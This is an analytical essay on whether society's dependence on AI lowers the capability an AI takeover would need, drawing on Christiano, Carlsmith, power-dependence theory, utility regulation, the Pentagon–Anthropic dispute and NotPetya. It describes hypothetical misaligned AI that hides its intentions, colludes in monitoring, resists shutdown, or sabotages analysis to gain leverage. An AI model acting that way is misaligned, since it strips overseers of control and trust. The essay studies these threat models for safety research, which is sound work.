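# Does dependence on AI make an AI takeover easier? The skeptical arguments and how they fare

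## What does it mean to say that dependence on AI makes takeover easier?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over a society against the will of its people, by force or otherwise. Researchers who worry about it mostly have in mind misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Money, computers and freedom from correction are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned system may have reason to take resources from people and resist correction, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

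How capable AI systems must be to seize power depends on the society they face. A country that has handed its payments, power grid and policing to AI could be an easier target than one where people still run them. The takeover threshold is the least capability AI systems would need for an attempted takeover of a given society to succeed. The lowered-threshold thesis is the claim that growing dependence on AI reduces that threshold. This thesis belongs to a later line of argument; older writing tended to imagine one system so far ahead of everyone else that the condition of society hardly mattered.

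Dependence is narrower than heavy use. It is the loss a society would suffer if a service stopped, given the substitutes it could find in time. So it turns partly on how much the society loses each day without the service, and partly on the substitution time, which is how long it takes to replace a lost service with a workable alternative. If the daily loss ℓ stays constant until a replacement arrives after τ days, then dependence D is roughly

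D ≈ ℓ × τ

If losing a payments system costs ten million dollars a day and a replacement is ready in three days, D is thirty million dollars. If the replacement takes six months, D is about 1.8 billion, even though people use the system just as much. The formula is a first approximation, since real losses seldom stay constant (a city copes far better with the first day without payments than with the thirtieth). It still shows why so much of the argument depends on the fallback, which is a way of providing a service without the system that normally provides it.

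People can also lose control without any coordinated seizure of power, by losing influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces them. This is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve human interests partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and so must keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, economies and states no longer need people for it, and voting and buying lose much of their influence.

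None of this requires anyone to intend harm. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long and approving commentary on the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the AI systems could be aligned and obedient throughout. They need not revolt or collude (act together against the interests of the people they serve).

Safety researchers make a similar distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems work to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people stop exercising control because they trust the systems or can no longer follow them. The lowered-threshold thesis holds that passive loss of control makes the active kind easier to bring about. One coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* took this view in an online reply to a critic, saying that the process the paper describes raises the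 risk of takeover, much as races between developers do. The coauthor conceded that the paper had not worked out the connection. Readers have to assemble the full argument from several sources.

### Three ways dependence could help

The founding text is *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a world that has used AI widely and profitably for years, and rejects the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. Some of the AI systems in this world seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well in the meantime because being useful is the best way to gain it. Christiano and later writers give three separate reasons why such a world would be easy to take over.

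**AI systems would already hold the positions needed for a takeover.** Christiano's later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), described a future in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle litigation, do most trading and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring, because bad behaviour by an AI system happens too fast for people to catch, and ordinary law enforcement relies on AI in the same way. Christiano thought that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed, and he did not consider this the controversial part of the talk. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems have this ability but do not want to use it.

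This saves the AI systems most of the work an outsider would have to do, such as breaking into networks, building or stealing weapons, and recruiting helpers, because they already have access. The 2019 essay describes an end state in which people keep formal authority (the recognised legal right to decide, own or give orders) but lose the effective control that normally goes with it (the practical ability to have a decision carried out). Military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. The AI systems would still need to be able to hide their intentions beforehand and act at about the same time, neither of which is trivial.

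**Switching the systems off would put people at a disadvantage to their rivals.** An off switch protects people only if they would use it. Christiano expected states that slowed down to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about firms, since a company that insists on strict human oversight competes against companies that have dropped it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), lists "erosion of control" among the ways humans could lose control of AI, and its account of rivalry between states explains why a government might accept this. Capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so a nation's power comes to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. A government that shuts down its own systems therefore loses power relative to its rivals.

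Dependence lowers the takeover threshold by making people slower to respond. Suppose a grid operator catches its AI system falsifying records. If shutdown means an afternoon of disruption, the operator shuts it down. If shutdown means a month of blackouts, the operator will deliberate first, and a system that only has to survive a hesitant response can be much less capable than one that has to survive a prompt one. At the same time, institutions come to depend less on people. People have always been able to threaten institutions by withholding their work, and Mowshowitz stresses that this threat lapses once the institutions can do without them. All of this is reasoning from incentives. These authors argue for the direction of the penalty for caution but don't measure its size, which is an empirical matter.

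**Fallback skills and equipment decay.** Kulveit and colleagues call the mechanism anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms stop training people for it and young people stop learning it. Skills therefore start to decline before the machines are ready, and the shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to automate, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The same logic should apply to equipment, since few firms will pay to maintain a manual control room that nobody staffs. In the formula above, τ grows while ℓ may not change, so the decay is easy to miss because output looks the same on ordinary days.

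Christiano's 2019 essay places the danger point where people can no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together more often than chance would predict. Until then, influence-seeking systems gain by behaving well, but once that point has passed they gain more by positioning themselves for the aftermath of a failure. Christiano guessed that this point would be crossed during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because those are the moments when the capacity to recover first drops below what is needed. He added that a society good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may reach the danger point without that warning.

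The second and third of these mechanisms are closely linked. A society with well-kept fallbacks could switch off its AI systems with little disruption, so solving the third problem would go a long way towards solving the second. Fallbacks would do less about the first. An AI system in charge of the police database holds that position even if the police also keep paper records, though the records limit how long the position is useful.

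### Does a takeover have to win a war?

In the comments under the essay, Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman argued about how its scenario ends. Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led readers to think no robot armies were involved, and cited a Vox article as an example. He thought the scenario ends with AI systems commanding military force that even a united humanity could not overcome, and that an honest description should make that plain.

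Christiano agreed about the end state but thought things would go wrong earlier, before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. He admitted that stressing these easier failures might mislead, since it makes unity and stability look like a solution when they only delay the problem. But he thought that stressing the robot army had a similar problem, because people would be in trouble whether or not a literal army existed. Shulman accepted that AI systems could act earlier because humanity is not united in practice, but maintained that either way AI ends up controlling the means of coercion. Christiano still thought the ignored order was an accurate picture, and that an overt robot takeover would follow the loss of control fairly soon, perhaps within about a year.

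The exchange matters here because it establishes what kind of takeover the capability threshold applies to. If takeover meant beating all of humanity in open war, dependence might make little difference to how capable the attacker had to be. Both men set the threshold lower than that, but largely because humanity is divided, which is a separate matter from its dependence on AI. A divided world would fall short of a united defence even with no AI in its infrastructure. So the exchange supports a threshold below the level of open war well, but gives weaker support to the claim that dependence lowers it.

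Dependence on a technology can expose a society to collapse without exposing it to takeover. At Christiano's 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether humanity was already this dependent on technology, given that a large fraction of people would die if the power grid went out. Christiano agreed that simultaneous failures of ordinary technology could be terrible, and said that if every car failed, that might be enough to kill everyone. He did not think this was a striking claim. A power grid cannot govern the society that depends on it, and a collapse becomes a takeover only if something is left afterwards that holds power and can keep it. The 2019 essay distinguishes its scenario from a normal accident in the same way: the influence-seeking systems are still running afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

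### One AI system or many

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith observes that the older literature concentrated on a single superintelligent system with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. He treats this as the extreme case of a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity's continued power depends on some combination of AI systems not choosing to seek power and people's active efforts to close off their options for doing so. Such a condition need not lead to harm, but safety then depends on the systems' motives and the safeguards around them, and no longer on their inability to take power.

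Carlsmith then sorts these conditions by how likely power-seeking is to succeed and how many AI systems it takes. Power-seeking may be easy, meaning very likely to succeed, or it may merely have a real chance. It may take one system or many. Multiple systems may coordinate, as when a monitoring system approves conduct it recognises as dangerous, or they may go wrong separately, as when people turn to one company's model for help against another's and find that it has stopped taking instructions too. He thinks people may well avoid a single dominant system, but his optimism depends on the presence and labour of other powerful AI systems, and relying on those also makes people vulnerable. The looser kinds of vulnerability seem to him much harder to avoid.

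Christiano makes a similar argument, comparing an AI takeover to a coup. In a world with many AI systems, one that behaves badly is generally not a major problem, because the others oppose it or report it. The danger is greater when all of them face the same choice together. Each system behaves as long as it expects the rest to side with people, since a rebellion would fail, but if enough systems expect the rest to rebel, it makes sense to join. A war or some other shock could change those expectations, and so could a few early defectors. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors it would take to set one off.

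There are therefore two thresholds for takeover, and dependence may move them in opposite directions. The threshold for a lone system could well rise, because more AI in the world means more capable guards. The threshold for many systems acting together could fall, because the guards would be among the attackers. The lowered-threshold thesis is strongest as a claim about the joint case, but Carlsmith points out that this case requires further explanation. Someone who predicts a coordinated takeover has to explain why the systems can coordinate, why doing so suits them when they would have to share the proceeds, and why they would not bargain with some group of people instead. Someone who predicts separate failures has to explain why they all happen within a short enough time.

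The answer may depend partly on how alike the AI systems are. Carlsmith expects copies of the same model to have highly correlated alignment, and he expects some correlation between models that different companies have trained by similar methods. A provider is an organisation that develops or runs AI models for others. A model lineage is a group of models descended from the same base model or trained on one another's outputs. A country can have a dozen providers but only two or three lineages.

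### Writing the threshold as a function

The dispute is easier to follow with a little notation. Let C be the capability of the AI systems that might attempt a takeover, and let C*(D) be the takeover threshold in a society whose dependence on AI is D. An attempt can succeed when

C ≥ C*(D)

The thesis is that C*(D) falls as D rises, with everything else about the society held fixed. If this is right, a system that is too weak to be dangerous today could become dangerous later without changing, because society has come to depend more on AI. A certification that a system is safe because it is weak could therefore become invalid as dependence grows.

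A skeptic can dispute this claim in three ways. The first is to argue that C* might stay flat as dependence grows, because dependence does not affect what stops AI systems from taking over. For example, a lasting takeover might require self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves if no people were left. If so, handing payroll over to AI would not bring a takeover closer. Human ownership and legal authority might be another such constraint.

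Dependence on AI might instead raise C*. An essay titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better in all these respects and increase people's effective control of their situation. If so, a society that relies on good AI could be harder to overthrow than one without it. But this shows only that dependence on trustworthy systems may raise C*, while the thesis concerns a society that has come to depend on some untrustworthy ones.

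Or C* might fall too little to matter. Here one needs a yardstick, and an obvious one is time. Invent a scale on which AI capability grows by ten points a year, currently stands at 60, and would reach the threshold of an undependent society at 100. That leaves four years. If dependence lowers the threshold to 95, the crossing comes six months sooner:

years lost = fall in C* ÷ yearly growth in C = 5 ÷ 10

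If dependence lowers the threshold to 70, only one of the four years remains. Nobody has such a scale, and the numbers only illustrate the argument. But the same fall in C* removes less time when capability grows faster. A skeptic could win this point by showing that AI progress is so fast that dependence barely changes the date, though such fast progress would not be reassuring.

One popular reply, that AI is too weak today to take over anything, does not settle the matter. It describes how far AI's current capability, C, falls short of C*(D), the capability a takeover would require at the current level of dependence, D. The thesis is about how C* changes as D changes. Christiano said in early 2023 that if every deep-learning system then running had turned on humanity, people would probably have been fine. He saw no conflict between this and his forecast, and there is none, because both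 C and D were low.

The other reply is that takeover is unlikely, perhaps because AI systems will never want it. That may be true, but the chance of a takeover depends both on whether AI systems would try and on whether they could succeed, and the thesis is only about the second. A house without a lock is easier to burgle than a house with one, even in a village without burglars. Someone can also reject the thesis and still think takeover alarmingly likely, because they believe a superintelligent system would defeat any society, dependent or not. On that view, C* hardly varies with D.

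Ability and motive are not fully separate, however. Carlsmith points out that an AI system nearly certain to succeed can ignore the costs of failing, whereas one with a modest chance has to weigh them. The definition of the threshold therefore needs to specify a probability of success. Dependence might give fairly ordinary systems a 5% chance of success without making a 95% chance any easier to reach. The lower chance might be enough for a reckless system to act on, but not for a cautious one.

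The curve may not be smooth either. Christiano's danger point, the day when recovery from a correlated failure becomes impossible, suggests a threshold that stays nearly level while fallbacks last and drops steeply once they are gone. A society could have years of reassuring experience before the drop and learn little from it about what was coming. This makes it equally hard to refute or confirm the thesis from the record of AI so far. No society has yet faced an AI takeover attempt, so evidence on the slope of C* has to come from cases in which people depended on something other than AI, such as a foreign supplier, a shared piece of software, or a pipeline that an opponent could close.

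## When does depending on a supplier give the supplier political power?

Many companies supply essential services without governing the people who depend on them. Few city dwellers could get through a week without electricity, and most would miss running water within a day. Shops depend on the firms that process card payments. Hospitals, banks and tax offices run much of their software on computers rented over the internet from cloud companies. These suppliers lobby, overcharge and sometimes get their way in the legislature, but water companies don't bring down governments by threatening to cut off the supply.

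Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis can point to utilities as an everyday counterexample. If being indispensable were enough to gain political power, utilities would have had it for a century. Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on what has kept utilities in check.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The standard theory comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as something that particular people possess. To say that someone has power is empty, he argued, until one adds over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. His central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

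Power(A over B) = Dependence(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere, allowing for the expense and trouble of switching. In Emerson's example, a home builder's dependence on a lender grows with the desire to build and falls with the number of other lenders in town. Emerson specified only these directions and left the exact function to later research. The measure of dependence introduced earlier, daily loss times substitution time, is one possible function. The daily loss ℓ represents how much the customer values the service, and the substitution time τ represents how hard it is to find elsewhere.

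Suppliers need things too, so the same equation also applies with A and B swapped. An electricity company has spent its money on wires and power stations that it cannot move to another country. It needs revenue from its customers, permits to dig up their streets, courts that make them pay their bills, and police who arrest people for stealing cable. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. In his account, two parties who badly need each other can control each other a good deal, but if they are equally dependent, neither has the advantage.

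A single household has less power over its electricity company than the company has over it, because it provides a tiny share of the company's revenue and is usually served by only one set of power lines. Emerson thought such unequal relations were unstable, and he derived four ways in which they move back towards balance. The weaker party can come to want the good less. It can find other sources, as when builders who depend on a monopoly lender welcome a second one. It can give the stronger party something else that it comes to value, such as status. Or the weaker parties can combine, so that the stronger one has to deal with them as a group. Emerson's example of combining was organised labour. A public regulator that sets electricity prices for every household in a region is another.

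He also used combination to explain why authority has limits. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the dean, but they would side with the professor if the dean demanded a car polish. Similarly, the courts generally back a utility that cuts off a customer for not paying, but the courts, the regulator and the other customers would oppose a utility that cut off a customer for voting the wrong way.

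Emerson distinguished restoring the balance of power from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. The weaker party remains dependent, and the stronger party can make new demands. The distinction matters for AI because a society that has grown comfortable with its AI suppliers' terms may look much like one that has restored the balance.

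The theory predicts which way things tend to move but not how fast. The two experiments Emerson reported involved small groups, whose members conformed more when they cared more about the group and less when other groups would accept them. National infrastructure is quite different, because finding another source can take years.

### How law turns indispensability into duties

Governments regulated utilities rather than wait for the balance to restore itself. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled the warehouses, and much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through them. The court reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use.

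American utility regulation developed around this idea. A company typically receives an exclusive territory and the chance to earn a fair return. In exchange, it must serve everyone in the territory who will pay, charge prices that a commission approves, and treat similar customers equally. Often it also cannot leave without permission. Under the Natural Gas Act, for example, an interstate pipeline company needs the federal regulator's approval to abandon a service. The law in England and Wales goes further, and since 1999 has barred water companies from disconnecting households even for failing to pay.

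As these companies have become more necessary, they have lost much of their freedom to withhold the service. If dependence on AI followed the same course, a skeptic could argue that the takeover threshold would stay the same, because the state would tighten its control as dependence grew.

The protection has gaps, though, because cloud companies mostly have no general duty to serve. Their customers rely on contracts and on being able to switch providers. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, aims to shorten τ by obliging cloud providers to help customers switch, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months.

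Regulated companies can also corrupt the people who regulate them. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted in 2021 that it had paid millions of dollars to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives in return for a law that rescued two nuclear plants at the public's expense. The company gained this influence without threatening a blackout or otherwise using its customers' dependence, and an AI system with money to spend could presumably do the same.

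A more basic limit is that utility law needs someone to enforce it. The regulator can fine the company, inspectors can enter the plant, and a court can appoint new managers, all because the company does not run the regulator, the courts or the police. A supplier that also ran those institutions could block enforcement.

### When is it worth holding out?

Suppose a city runs its tax collection, benefits and building permits on one cloud company's computers. The company demands a tax exemption that would cost the city $60 million and threatens to cut the service if the city refuses. Let K be the cost of conceding. If the city expects the company to carry out the threat, it should refuse when

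ℓ × τ < K

If the city loses $2 million a day and a replacement will be ready in 20 days, refusing costs $40 million. Conceding costs $60 million, so the city refuses. The two costs would be equal if the replacement took K ÷ ℓ, or 30 days. The table starts from this example and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Daily loss (ℓ) | Days to replace (τ) | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding (K) | City's better choice |
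|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2m | 20 | $40m | $60m | Refuse |
| Replacement takes longer | $2m | 45 | $90m | $60m | Concede |
| Same, but paper forms halve the loss | $1m | 45 | $45m | $60m | Refuse |
| Slow replacement, no paper forms, much larger demand | $2m | 45 | $90m | $500m | Refuse |

The last row supports the skeptic most. Leverage worth $90 million is enough to extract a tax break but far too little to gain control of the city, because people will put up with a great deal of disruption before they hand over their government. Takeover is about the largest demand anyone could make, so a supplier would need to be able to inflict a comparably large loss.

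A patient supplier could get around this by asking for less each time. In the starting case, refusing costs the city $40 million. Suppose the company makes ten demands of $30 million each. If the city judges each demand separately, it will concede every time and lose $300 million, when refusing the first would have cost $40 million. A city that sees the series coming should count the later demands as part of K. It might do better still to concede once, start building a replacement immediately, and refuse the second demand when τ has fallen to almost nothing. The city would have to notice the pattern and still employ people who can build the replacement.

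All of this assumes that the company would carry out the threat, which is doubtful. Say it earns a profit of $100,000 a day from the city and has four years left on the contract. If it cuts the service, the city leaves for good, and the company loses about $146 million in profit to punish a refusal over a $60 million exemption. It would also face lawsuits, and every other city on its books would start looking for a second supplier. If the city puts the chance of a real cut-off at p, the condition for refusing becomes

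p × ℓ × τ < K

In the table's second row, the city should therefore refuse unless it thinks the chance is above two in three, which is high for a supplier with this much to lose.

Utilities probably behave well more from fear of their own losses than from goodwill. That fear is the part of the comparison that applies least to misaligned AI. A misaligned system may care about revenue only as a means to something else, and if it expects its takeover to succeed, it has no reason to fear losing a contract. Its need for electricity, chips and repairs would still be a separate constraint.

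Extortion also differs from the scenarios that Christiano describes. A supplier engaged in extortion says openly what it wants, and the customer can refuse. In Christiano's scenarios, the AI systems behave well until they are in a position to ignore orders, and they make no demands that anyone could refuse. The holding-out calculation is therefore a good guide to takeover by blackmail but a poor one to takeover by systems that already occupy the important positions.

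### Power without an open threat

Political scientists have long argued that suppliers can get their way without threatening anybody. Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), pointed out that businesses decide how many people have jobs and how much gets built, and that governments' survival depends on the results. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it cannot easily order the firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Officials who know that a reform will scare off investment may drop it before any executive asks them to.

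The holding-out calculation misses this because it starts only when someone makes a demand. But business's privileged position has never amounted to rule. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) showed that American business repeatedly lost legislative fights over pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and recovered its influence later. Firms also want different things. Lindblom's argument makes it likely that heavy dependence on AI companies would lead governments to treat them leniently. That could indirectly make a takeover easier if the leniency extended to rules meant to catch misaligned systems.

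Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen, in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), described a newer kind of power that works through consumers. Many people use and like the services of companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber, so a politician who acts against one of these companies seems to be acting against its users. When New York's mayor proposed to cap the number of ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the cap and invited them to complain to the city. The mayor shelved the cap. In Emerson's account, dependent parties can combine against the party they depend on, but here the dependent customers joined the supplier against their own regulator.

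Culpepper and Thelen thought the alliance was fragile because it weakens when people think about a company as citizens rather than as consumers, for example after a privacy scandal. New York did impose a cap in 2018. Still, the argument applies to AI more directly than the water company example does, because people don't feel loyal to their water company but could become quite loyal to the provider of an AI assistant they consult all day. They might also become loyal to the assistant itself.

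The most awkward case for the skeptic is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink to communicate and to fly drones. That September, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage to the waters near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said he had switched off coverage there, but Isaacson later clarified that it had never been on. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report.

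Ukraine would have suffered enormous losses without Starlink, and no other company had a comparable network. SpaceX, however, would have lost little revenue by cutting Ukraine off. Elon Musk, a foreign businessman, could therefore decide during the war whether the Ukrainian army would carry out a particular operation.

The skeptic can reply that Musk gained only a veto. He did not choose Ukraine's generals or set its war aims. SpaceX also depended heavily on the US government for contracts and licences, and in 2023 the Pentagon put Starlink's service to Ukraine under a formal contract. But a veto over military operations is close to the situation Christiano imagined, in which commanders give an order and nobody carries it out. Ukraine kept its government because the veto covered one service in one place, whereas the lowered-threshold thesis is about the same kind of veto covering most services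 at once.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government had a dispute with Anthropic while the US military was using the company's AI model, Claude, in a war. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the dispute to a July 2025 contract. The contract let the Pentagon use Claude on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

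The Pentagon used Claude widely and depended on it for reading and analysis, but Claude did not control anything. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Analysts used it to sort and summarise intelligence, partly through Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

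In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused on February 26. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. On March 3 Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that Mayer Brown notes had never been applied to an American firm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered the products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

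Pentagon officials justified all this with reasoning similar to the lowered-threshold thesis. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quoted a statement that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command." Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

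#### How long did switching take?

Estimates of how long switching would take depended on what people counted. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Kahn expected the security reviews to be much slower, since even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon. She also worried that analysts who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes its replacement made. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

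The transition's actual pace was nearer the slow end of the range. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of it by June. The 180-day period ended on September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 10 Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90% and said the Maven work had moved months earlier. On October 5, seven months after the removal order, the Pentagon said the department no longer used Claude, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported that the department had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in several different systems.

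Customers with more than one supplier had an easier time. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single language model. Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

#### What did the courts decide?

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models already running on national security systems. She also thought officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, and afterwards the government kept discussing work with a newer Anthropic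 model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law, which the majority read to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and that any company replacing Anthropic would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

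The majority's point about new versions holds regardless of the legal question. A customer who needs the latest model depends on whoever trains it, even if the supplier can't control the copy already installed. There is no real equivalent for electricity or water.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon has already replaced Anthropic's product.

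#### Who had power over whom?

On the central question, this case supports the skeptic. The state ordered an important supplier out, and the supplier left. Anthropic resisted only by refusing to sign and filing two lawsuits. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it on classified networks. Anthropic claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so the customer seems to have had more power. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban, many of them in sympathy, but this popularity did not save the contract.

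Hegseth also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. His first announcement barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but Judge Lin blocked that order. If it had stood, the company might have lost much of its private business too, and would have needed the government's goodwill even more. The order would have increased the government's existing power advantage, the opposite of what Emerson's four operations do.

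Defenders of the thesis can point to the delay. The world's most powerful military needed seven months to remove a program that mostly summarised documents, and for part of that time it was using the program in a war while calling its maker a threat to national security. Stopping at once would have been too disruptive, and according to the thesis, the same hesitation would give a misaligned system time to act. Switching suppliers also did not fully free the Pentagon from suppliers' conditions, because OpenAI amended its own agreement after a public backlash to add limits on surveillance.

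The seven months also went smoothly because Anthropic kept the service running. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* quotes Hegseth's announcement that the company would continue to provide it, and Amodei said he did not want soldiers to lose important tools during major combat operations. Because the old system worked until the new one was ready, the daily loss ℓ stayed low however long the replacement took. If Claude had stopped on February 27, the Pentagon would have faced the full loss for at least as long as it needed to begin moving, which Stanley put at a month or more. Nobody has published an estimate of that loss.

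Anthropic was a law-abiding company with employees, investors and a planned stock market listing to protect. It stated its terms openly and went to court when it objected. Claude took no part in the dispute. The case is good evidence that a government can still dismiss an AI supplier that obeys the law. A misaligned system could have hidden its objections, corrupted the analysis it was producing, or stopped work when it suited it best, and the Pentagon would then have had to carry out the same seven-month replacement without the system's help.

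## How quickly have societies recovered when large digital systems failed?

The Pentagon replaced Claude while Claude was still running, but large digital systems usually fail before a replacement is in place. Reports, filings and testimony make it possible to reconstruct three failures in detail: the NotPetya malware in 2017, the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

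Past recoveries give some support to skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis. When a large digital system fails, staff switch to paper, telephones and other suppliers, and engineers restore the system within days or weeks. The substitution time τ is short and manual work limits the daily loss ℓ, so dependence is smaller than it looks on an ordinary working day. If the same holds for AI, heavy use of it need not lower the takeover threshold by much.

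### NotPetya at Maersk

The NotPetya malware made Windows computers unusable by encrypting their disks, then displayed a ransom demand as a disguise. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military intelligence, delivered it through an update to MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction for the US Department of Energy, puts three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine. The malware reached at least 65 countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

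Maersk, a Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers, had MEDoc on a server in its Ukrainian office. An administrator logged in to that server the day before the attack, and the malware stole the login details. On June 27 it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, and within about an hour the company's computer systems were down worldwide. Cranes and entry gates malfunctioned at 17 port terminals. In the Copenhagen office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked, as Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of technology, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The internet phones had failed too, and Banks had his assistant copy phone numbers onto paper.

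The ships kept sailing. Maersk (2017) told investors that August that it had kept full control of its vessels throughout, and that staff had worked around the missing systems by hand. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had spent ten days with no IT and that volumes had fallen by only 20%, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Taken at face value, the loss was

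0.2 × 10 days = 2 days of normal shipping

If everything had stopped, the loss would have been ten. Manual work cut ℓ by four-fifths but didn't change τ. The four-fifths figure probably overstates how much the manual work helped, since many of those containers were already at sea when the attack came, and a ship takes weeks to get from Asia to Europe.

To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a copy of its Active Directory, the Microsoft database that records who may use which machine. It found an undamaged one in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the malware arrived. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and the corporate jet collected him and the drive. Banks thought the copy saved as much as four weeks. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk took thirteen days to restore its global applications, so without the power cut it might have taken closer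 to six weeks.

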